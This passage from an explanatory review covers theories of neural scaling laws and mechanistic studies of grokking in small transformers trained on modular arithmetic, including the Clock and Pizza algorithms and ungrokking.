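Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure, made up of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a small network had to say whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, generally starting with the common ones, while the average loss across all puzzles fell smoothly and roughly as predicted. This would explain how new abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. An ability appears suddenly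 if it depends on one skill, or on several with similar frequencies, and gradually if it depends on skills with widely different frequencies.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia, a family of openly released language models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those tokens need many skills at once. The researchers thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

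They also looked for the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. Tokens went in the same group if training on them would push the model's parameters in similar directions. Many groups made sense, including one whose tokens all continued a numerical sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should shrink with rank at a rate set by Pythia's scaling exponent. The expected slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

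Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, later found a problem with the expected slope. Michaud and colleagues had fitted Pythia's loss without a term for the part that no model can remove. Including one nearly doubles the exponent and changes the expected slope to roughly −1.15. This is closer to the measured slope, but the method's uncertainty of 0.2 is too large to distinguish between the two expected slopes.

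Comparing the exponents for parameters and data gives a better test. The predicted exponent for data, α/(α+1), is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters, so the loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents fit this order, at 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Epoch AI's corrected exponents reverse it, at 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, and the theory would predict 0.26 for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, which the model equates with the exponent for data. The paper also offers alternative models, including one in which the exponents for parameters and steps are equal.

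### Exponents from the statistics of text

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) derives a scaling law from Zipf's law while assuming little about networks. Zipf's law implies Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer. Heaps' law implies Hilberg's hypothesis, which describes how much more predictable a text becomes as a reader sees more of it, and that implies a scaling law. Putting a measured property of real text into Michaud and colleagues' formulas gives exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters, two to three times what Kaplan and colleagues found. Part of the gap may arise because Kaplan and colleagues' laws lack a term for irreducible loss. But measured exponents vary so much between studies that Dębowski doubts whether theoretical derivations can account for all of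 them.

Dębowski illustrates the theorems with an artificial text source called a Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a number and the result of a coin flip permanently assigned to that number. The numbers follow Zipf's law, so some appear very often and others almost never. A learner that only records each coin flip the first time it appears will improve as a power of the amount of data, even though the coin flips follow no rule it could discover. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence that a model has done more than memorise facts.

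The most precise prediction from text statistics concerns the exponent for data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, began with the fact that earlier words help to predict the next one, but distant words help less. They measured two exponents. The first, γ, describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more preceding tokens are considered. With n preceding tokens, the uncertainty exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^−γ. The second, β, describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n positions apart, the strength of the link is proportional to n^−β.

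A network can learn to use a token n places back only if the training text is long enough for the link to stand out from chance. In D tokens, chance fluctuations are about 1/√D in size, so the greatest usable distance n* is the one at which

(n*)^−β ≈ D^(−1/2), which gives n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the loss it has left to remove is the extra uncertainty at n*:

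(n*)^−γ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent is therefore γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Ten times as much TinyStories text should therefore lengthen the usable context 3.7 times and remove about a third of the remaining loss. To check, the researchers trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style language models from scratch on different amounts of text. The measured exponents matched the predictions within error over most of the range. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths will fall on a single line after rescaling by γ and β, and they mostly did.

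The formula applies only when more data would improve the model but a bigger network or more computation would not, and it gives no exponent for parameters or compute. In these experiments the usable context reached a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in 100,000 or more at once. The prediction is also not fully independent of training, because the researchers needed well-trained language models to estimate γ. However, several quite different kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

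### Power laws from the network

The newer camp starts with softmax, the function that a language model uses to produce probabilities. The network gives every possible next token a score y, and softmax converts the scores:

p_i = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + e^(y_2) + …)

No finite score gives a probability of exactly 1. With two candidates, a lead of 2 points gives the favourite a probability of 0.88, a lead of 4 gives 0.98 and a lead of 8 gives 0.9997. When the next token is nearly certain, as it often is, the distribution is called "peaked", and training keeps pushing the scores apart. But each extra point of lead lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the slope that drives training gets smaller.

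*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) shows that this slowdown produces a power law by itself. Let s be the overall scale of the scores. The errors that remain are mostly close calls, in which the best two candidates had nearly equal scores before scaling, and the share of cases close enough to matter shrinks as 1/s. The loss is then proportional to 1/s and its slope to 1/s². Gradient descent changes s at a speed proportional to the slope, so

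ds/dt ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3)

where t is training time, measured so that larger steps count for more. Halving the removable loss takes eight times as long, whatever the text is about. The argument needs peaked distributions and enough variety in the data for some close calls, but it needs no power law in the data.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) adds two arguments about size. A network represents many more concepts than can fit without overlap in its width (the number of values it uses to represent each token), and the interference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Its layers mostly do similar work, so their errors average out, leaving an error proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as width² × depth. If width and depth grow together, each grows as N^(1/3), and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). Training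 on fresh text makes training time roughly proportional to data, so the exponent for data is also 1/3. The best split of compute between parameters and data gives an exponent of 1/6, so halving the removable loss takes 64 times the compute. Liu and Gore argue that the type of text and the details of the architecture change only the coefficients, the numbers in front of these power laws.

Epoch AI's corrected exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are close to 1/3, and Liu and Gore found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for training time in four Pythia models. Their other fits are less persuasive because Liu and Gore mostly fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients and the irreducible loss. Leaving the irreducible loss free can make a range of exponents look right. They also left out some small models and short runs, since the theory covers only large, well-trained models. They acknowledge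 that the hypothesis needs more testing.

Most language models are transformers, which have a softmax in every attention head, a component that weights earlier tokens by relevance, as well as a final softmax that gives the next-token probabilities. The original one-third theory identified the final softmax as the bottleneck. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) found that attention is the more likely one. In a toy network with two softmaxes, either could slow the fall in loss to a one-third power law if it had to learn a peaked distribution. Late in Pythia's training, the scores inside some attention heads grew roughly as the cube root of training time, as the theory requires, but the scores for the final output did not.

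The researchers then trained a small language model to copy the raw scores of an already trained one, which bypasses the final softmax. The scores in some attention heads kept growing, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent near 1/3. This is better evidence than a fitted loss curve because the researchers tested the theory's prediction about what happens inside the network. The exponent had looked right even when the theory attributed it to the wrong softmax, so a good fit reveals little about mechanism. The theory neglects the noise in real training, and this experiment does not test the claims about width and depth.

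### Random walks with no power law in them

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws appear when the data contain no power law. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 lines and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing a line at random each time. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the results far better than exponential curves did.

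So the loss can follow a power law even when the data do not. Zipf's law might still be the cause in language, but it's no longer the only candidate. Part of the effect may just be sampling error, which would make the excess loss fall as 1/D, a power law, even for someone who only counted how often each point followed each other point. Like the coin flips, a random graph contains nothing to understand beyond a long table of connections.

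The same experiments cast doubt on the universality hypothesis, because the exponent varied with the data and perhaps with the training recipe. Barkeshli and colleagues used data that came closer to real English in stages. The exponent for parameters was 0.98 for sequences generated from the frequencies of token pairs, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, 0.50 for text from a two-layer one, and about 0.5 for real web text. It was 0.35 in another set of experiments on real text, which used a different rule for setting step sizes and starting values as the network grows. The researchers treat the comparison between the two results for real text as preliminary.

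Liu and Gore's possible answer is that the next step of a random walk is far from certain, so the condition about peaked distributions may not hold. They also allow for an early phase of training, before the predictions become peaked, in which exponents depend on the data. They suggest that Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 belong to this phase and that the exponent later rises to about 1/3. Liu and colleagues object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored irreducible loss. The correction to the Pythia exponent shows that this omission can nearly halve an exponent, which would be enough to explain the gap from 1/3.

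The two camps make different predictions about several experiments:

| Change | If the power law comes from the data | If it comes from softmax and the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a different kind of text | The exponent changes | The exponent stays near 1/3 and the coefficients change |
| Reuse the same text for more steps | Gains stop once the network has learned the patterns that are common enough to detect | Gains can continue if the text is varied enough |
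| Reduce how sharply attention must focus | No particular reason to expect a new exponent | Learning may speed up |

If the prediction about reused text is correct and training is limited by the number of steps rather than the amount of data, as Liu and Gore argue, companies have less reason to worry about running out of new text.

### Whether a theory of deep learning is possible

A successful theory of scaling would predict the exponents of realistic models in advance, and none can yet do so reliably. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) ask why the loss follows a power law and what determines the exponent, and answer "We still do not know." Michaud co-wrote the paper, so that answer applies to his own theory too. The paper cites Cagnetta and colleagues' work as recent progress.

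They nonetheless argue that a theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble the mechanics of physics. Like the gas law, it would describe broad quantities, such as the loss, and make numerical predictions. Researchers have an unusual advantage because they wrote the training rule and can record every parameter at every step, but the interactions among billions of parameters make the theory hard to work out.

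Some of their evidence comes from simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. A network without the nonlinear operations between its layers learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later, which resembles the order in Michaud's theory. Other results come from treating a network as infinitely wide. Such a network either barely changes its internal representations during training or reshapes them to fit the data, depending on the scale of its starting values. Networks of ordinary size show the same two behaviours.

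The curvature of the loss is one of the best examples. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, a training step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train ordinary networks with all the data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays close to that value. It stops there because the overshooting itself moves the network towards flatter ground, but theorists cannot yet fully explain why it rises.

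Theorists in learning mechanics have also worked out a method, now used by developers, for adjusting a network's settings as it gets wider, so that a step size tuned on a small model remains nearly right for a large one. Developers can then do most of the tuning on small models, which takes less compute. The argument for the method concerns infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why it works so well at practical widths.

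Simon and colleagues also point out that networks with different architectures, and sometimes different training data, often develop similar internal representations. If so, a simple theory might cover many of them. They admit that the apparent similarity depends heavily on the measure used.

They also respond to the complaint that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large networks are recent, that experiments are now quick, and that major sciences usually took decades. This is a fair reply because it shows that past failure is weak evidence that a theory is impossible, but it does not show that one will arrive.

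Another complaint is that the systems that theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues mostly concede this, but answer that theories of small pieces are already useful. The method for transferring step sizes supports their answer. But researchers could accumulate useful theories of small pieces for a long time without combining them into a theory of the whole, which Simon and colleagues promise in their title.

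Some critics think the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues say it needs both, which seems right, but the theory of data may be harder to develop. Nobody has a general mathematical description of the structure in natural text, and the dispute over exponents is partly about whether that structure matters.

The last objection they consider is that AI will understand itself before people do. They think it more likely that the breakthroughs will come from people working with AI. Liu and colleagues worked this way, using AI tools to brainstorm and formulate mathematical claims but writing the proofs themselves. The forecast could easily turn out wrong. Their better reply is that human oversight of AI requires a theory people can follow. A theory that only machines could follow would not improve researchers' understanding.

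The evidence shows that training has regularities that mathematics can describe and sometimes explain. This is an advance on the situation Rahimi complained about in 2017, but Simon and colleagues themselves say that theory plays little part in everyday practice and that training large models is still closer to alchemy than to science.

### Training and intelligence

Even if learning mechanics let researchers calculate every scaling exponent before training, they would not yet know what a model had learned from its data or how it used that to translate a sentence.

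Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the search for the computations inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They say learning mechanics is furthest from the psychology. The claim that capability can outrun the understanding of intelligence is mainly about the biology and the psychology.

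How much scaling theory could reveal about what models learn depends on which explanation is right. If the universality hypothesis is correct, even a complete explanation of the exponents would reveal almost nothing, because the exponents would be the same whether a model was trained on novels or tax law. The data theories would reveal a little more. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula relates the amount of training text to how much of the preceding text a model can make use of. If Michaud and colleagues are right, understanding a network would mean listing its skills, and researchers could forecast a new ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This could in principle work for abilities that have no benchmark, but researchers would still have to think of the skill and work out how to count it.

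Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist and neuroscientist who worked with Cagnetta on the text statistics, wants a science of intelligence that covers both brains and machines. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026), he estimates that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about a hundred million. A brain runs on 20 watts, whereas training a model can take tens of megawatts. Image classifiers still make mistakes when someone alters a picture in ways no person would notice. A theory of scaling explains why a transformer's loss falls at a certain rate as the data increase, but not why a child needs 100,000 times fewer words than the model.

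Liu and colleagues suggest that training may be slow because of how attention learns to focus. Attention can draw on any of the preceding text, but usually only a few words matter, and the network has to learn which ones. A network with more built-in structure might not need to focus so sharply and could learn faster. They also consider the possibility that picking a few relevant things out of a vast number is an essential part of intelligence, which would make the slow learning unavoidable. They leave the question open. If the slowness is avoidable, the one-third law results from how people currently build transformers, and a better design could avoid it.

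## Grokking in small networks: the experiments and what was learned

Nobody can list what a large language model has learned, but researchers have come close to doing so for much smaller networks trained on arithmetic. Researchers first reported grokking in these networks, which are small enough to analyze in detail, and have since traced how the arithmetic rule forms inside one.

### Filling in the blanks of a table

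In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables that, like a multiplication table, give the result of combining two symbols. One table was for division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 0 comes after 96, and x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4 or even that the symbols stood for numbers. The researchers trained the network on a random half of the 9,312 entries and tested it on the rest.

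The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. It got nearly all the training entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the test entries it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again. A developer who had stopped at 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network could only memorise.

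This run was chosen to show how late generalisation can begin. It lasted ten times as long as most of the others and used no weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's parameters. But delayed generalisation was typical for every operation when the training set was close to the minimum the network needed to generalise in the time allowed. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together.

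Within a certain range, a network trained on less data still reached 100% accuracy but took longer, whereas less data normally lowers final accuracy. On a table of the ways to rearrange five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries used for training, each further 1% of data removed added 40 to 50% to the median number of steps before the network generalised. Five such cuts would make that time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed.

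Weight decay helped more than anything else the researchers tried. On the same table, it more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives.

The network failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training entries, even when they made up 95% of the table. Its training score therefore looked like that of a network that was about to generalise.

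Power and colleagues also found a clue to how the successful networks worked. When they plotted the parameters that a network used to score its possible answers, the numbers for modular addition lay roughly in a circle, and repeatedly adding 8 traced a path around it.

### Addition on a circle

A year later, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer with fewer than 250,000 parameters on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

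The network places each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn leads back to the start, the "modulo" takes care of itself. The network doesn't store the angles, however. It stores the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and combines them using the school identities for the sum of two angles:

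cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. The answer should be 2, since 9 is one full turn of 7 plus 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, and the coordinates are

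cos(5w) = −0.2225, sin(5w) = −0.9749

cos(4w) = −0.9010, sin(4w) = −0.4339

The identities give

cos(9w) = 0.2005 − 0.4230 = −0.2225

sin(9w) = 0.8784 + 0.0965 = 0.9749

These are also the coordinates of 2, so the candidate c = 2 gets a score of (−0.2225)² + 0.9749² = 1. The candidate c = 3 has coordinates −0.9010 and 0.4339, and gets 0.2005 + 0.4230 = 0.62. Repeating the calculation for every candidate and for the other two frequencies gives this table:

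| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer here, but the margin is small, and with a larger modulus it can shrink almost to zero. Modulo 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

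Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used the sines and cosines found in it by altering the network and measuring the effect on its answers. When they deleted everything in its output except the parts belonging to the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. When they blocked the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among the 113 answers. This is strong evidence that the network used the sines and cosines to compute its answers, and almost no evidence this complete exists for language models.

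### The rule forms before the score moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for its beginnings in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, which are numbers computed from a network's internals that change gradually as a mechanism forms. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the algorithm becomes able to produce correct answers on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed. Removing the frequencies does little damage while the network relies on memorised answers, but the excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

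| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation, in this case the addition on circles. This circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs, while the test loss barely changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been masking the circuit's effect.

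The research group Google PAIR describes the same pattern in its explainer on grokking, in a network that has to ignore distracting digits. Most of its parameters moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one. The test loss fell sharply only when the last connections to the distracting digits disappeared.

Jacob Steinhardt, who in 2022 had cited grokking as evidence that networks can change abruptly, co-wrote the study of addition modulo 113. The study somewhat weakens his example. The test score changed abruptly, but the network had been changing for thousands of epochs, and someone taking the right measurements could have seen it.

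Nobody could have used the restricted loss at the time, because it requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies, but even this requires knowing that the network will use frequencies at all. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them retrospectively. The measures also did not show when the jump would come. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no way to forecast when.

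### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks with perfect scores may work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied how much the attention could adapt to the input. With ordinary attention, the networks seemed to use the method just described, which the researchers named the Clock. When attention was fixed to always give both numbers equal weight, the networks were just as accurate but appeared to use another method, the Pizza.

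The Clock multiplies coordinates together, which is awkward for a network with fixed attention, while the Pizza only averages them. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the two numbers lie on the circle at 257.1° and 205.7°, and their midpoint lies inside the circle at 231.4°. Doubling that angle gives 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the angle of 2. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc like cuts in a pizza.

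The drawback is that the halfway point may be close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The Pizza's score for a candidate is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

so even the right answer gets a weak score when a and b are far apart on the circle. The sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3.

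Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. When they kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle alone got 33% of the sums right, and three together got 91%. The complete network got them all right because its circles failed on different sums.

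They also found many networks that fitted neither description. By a fairly strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them in lines or twisted curves, which the researchers left for later study. All the networks had perfect test scores, so the circle-based account of modular addition covered only a minority of the networks that had learned it.

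### The disputed middle step

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Each frequency in the networks narrows the answer in a similar but less exact way, by favouring a group of candidates that are close together on its circle. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed that pattern.

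In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), an overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, downloaded the networks published with the 2023 study and examined the signals going into their neurons. In the supposed Clock network, these signals formed the same filled disc as in the Pizza network. They were also strongest when a and b were close together, which the 2023 study had taken as the mark of a Pizza. The team found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

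A network can get from averaging to the right answer without ever multiplying two inputs. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ), where φ is a shift that differs from neuron to neuron. That sum equals

2 cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

and its square is

2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) × (1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ))

Squaring has turned half the sum into the whole sum and doubled the shift. If the neuron's effect on candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), and the shifts of the different neurons are spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted terms cancel. What remains is proportional to

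cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c))

which has the Clock's score as one factor and a Pizza-like weakness for distant pairs as the other.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found this arrangement in trained two-layer networks. Each neuron's outgoing shift was twice its incoming shift, and the shifts within each frequency were spread almost evenly. They compare this to a majority vote among noisy neurons. The algebra is exact only for a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs. Neurons in ordinary networks usually set negative inputs to zero instead, but the pattern appeared in those networks too.

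The main outline of the 2023 account still holds. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied represent numbers on circles at a few frequencies and score candidate answers by something close to cos(w(a+b−c)). Researchers disagree about how the networks get from the two numbers to their sum. Some still use the older description. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), for example, treats the Clock as the known mechanism in this kind of network.

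*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) reports the newest measurements of the 2023 network, which show what happens when one number's point on the circle moves slightly. In an ideal Clock, a tiny circle of such movements produces a tiny circle in the result. In the trained network it produced an ellipse, typically about twice as long as it was wide. At 1 to 21% of the points tested, depending on the frequency, the result was also flipped as if in a mirror. An ideal Pizza, which doubles an angle and leaves the length alone, would give ellipses exactly twice as long as wide and no flips, so the network seems closer to the Pizza but matches neither. The distortion had almost no bearing on how strongly the network's output favored the right answer, and the measurement relies on inputs that the network never receives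 in normal use. The distortion may therefore not matter much, but the recovered algorithm does not describe it.

If the revision is right, the best-known example of networks getting equal scores with different algorithms is weaker than it looked, though the general point still holds. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, forms a doughnut-shaped surface where the others form a disc. They regard the disc as a flattened doughnut and so count both as one family. Whether that makes them the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include in the definition of an algorithm. For example, two programs can sort a list by the same general method and share no code.

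### Explained, but afterwards

For this task, researchers understood the capability about a year after it appeared. This is encouraging because the trained network contained a rule that nobody had put there, yet people could write it down, test it and argue about it.

The conditions were very favourable, though, because the researchers already knew what the network was supposed to compute and could check every possible input. In a later review of his original write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Neel Nanda calls the work a proof of concept on a problem where interpretability was "unusually easy". He thinks people often overrate it, and he notes that he and his colleagues never fully understood some details of even this model. Nanda and colleagues also warned that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on this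 one task.

A small change in the task can make a familiar mechanism hard to recognize. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers who trained transformers on modular multiplication found that the networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. But multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, 5 × 4 is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6, because 3⁶ equals 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* therefore looks for waves along the exponents rather than the numbers themselves. Power and colleagues had pointed out the equivalence in 2022, so researchers knew where to look, but nobody has a comparable hint for most of what a language model does.

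Researchers no longer understand these small networks only in retrospect. He and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of training, that the frequencies within each neuron compete, and that the one whose random starting values make it strongest and best aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate. A researcher could in principle inspect the network before training and predict which frequency each neuron will end up with. Predicting this in advance would count as understanding on the researchers' part, though so far the result concerns a network with 512 neurons.

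The network trained on addition modulo 113 meets a modest standard for understanding, since it learned a correct rule that carries over to new cases. After training on 30% of the pairs, it can add the other 70%, and its answers go wrong when researchers disable the rule. But it can work only with those pairs. It has no symbol for 113, cannot add modulo 97 without further training, and has learned nothing that connects the symbol for 5 with five of anything.

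## Why generalisation comes late, and whether lateness signals understanding

A network that has memorised its training data already answers every training question correctly, so it is not obvious why further training should teach it a rule, or why that should take so long. Researchers have at least four explanations, each supported by experiments in which the delay appears or disappears as expected. But linear models, which have no hidden circuits to discover, can also generalise late. This weakens grokking as evidence that a network has come to understand something.

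### When a rule costs less than a memory

Even after a network gets every training answer right, it can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its parameters, which gives the right answers higher scores. Weight decay opposes this growth by penalising the sum of the squared parameters, whose square root is the network's norm. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that when two circuits both get the training answers right, this conflict leads gradient descent to strengthen the more efficient one, meaning the one that produces higher scores for the same norm.

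A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit already covers the new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit is therefore more efficient. If it also takes longer to form, the network memorises first and shifts to the general one later. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two ready-made lookup tables in place of circuits. Generalisation was delayed when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn, but not when they removed either condition.

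Varma and colleagues then predicted that a network that has already grokked should lose the rule if training continues on too little data. As far as they knew, nobody had reported this effect. They trained a transformer on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training it on a small subset of them. The network received no new examples, and its training accuracy stayed at 100%, but when the subset was small enough, its accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. They called this ungrokking. As they had also predicted, the amount of data at which it happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

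Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six settled at middling accuracy. But the critical size depended on where training started. One network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70% accuracy, while networks that already had the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified.

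Soares said he would be impressed if researchers identified a strange failure in advance, and ungrokking is a small example. The theory still doesn't explain why the general circuit forms more slowly. It also relies on weight decay, although the slowest network that Power and colleagues described generalised without any. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without weight decay, but they did not test this.

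### Slow starts and stalled training

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the size of the parameters at the start. In their account, networks generalise best when the norm lies in a middle range, but they can fit the training data with any norm above it. A network that starts with too large a norm quickly finds a memorising solution nearby and then has to wait for weight decay to shrink it. If weight decay shrinks the norm w at a rate γ, then

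w(t) = w₀e^(−γt)

and getting from the starting norm w₀ to a suitable norm w_c takes a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

If this is right, enlarging the starting parameters should produce grokking on ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues produced it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though they also had to use small training sets. With 1,000 film reviews and starting parameters six times the usual size, a network fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps. At the usual size the delay disappeared, which may be why developers rarely notice grokking. Liu and colleagues also almost eliminated grokking on addition by keeping the norm small throughout training.

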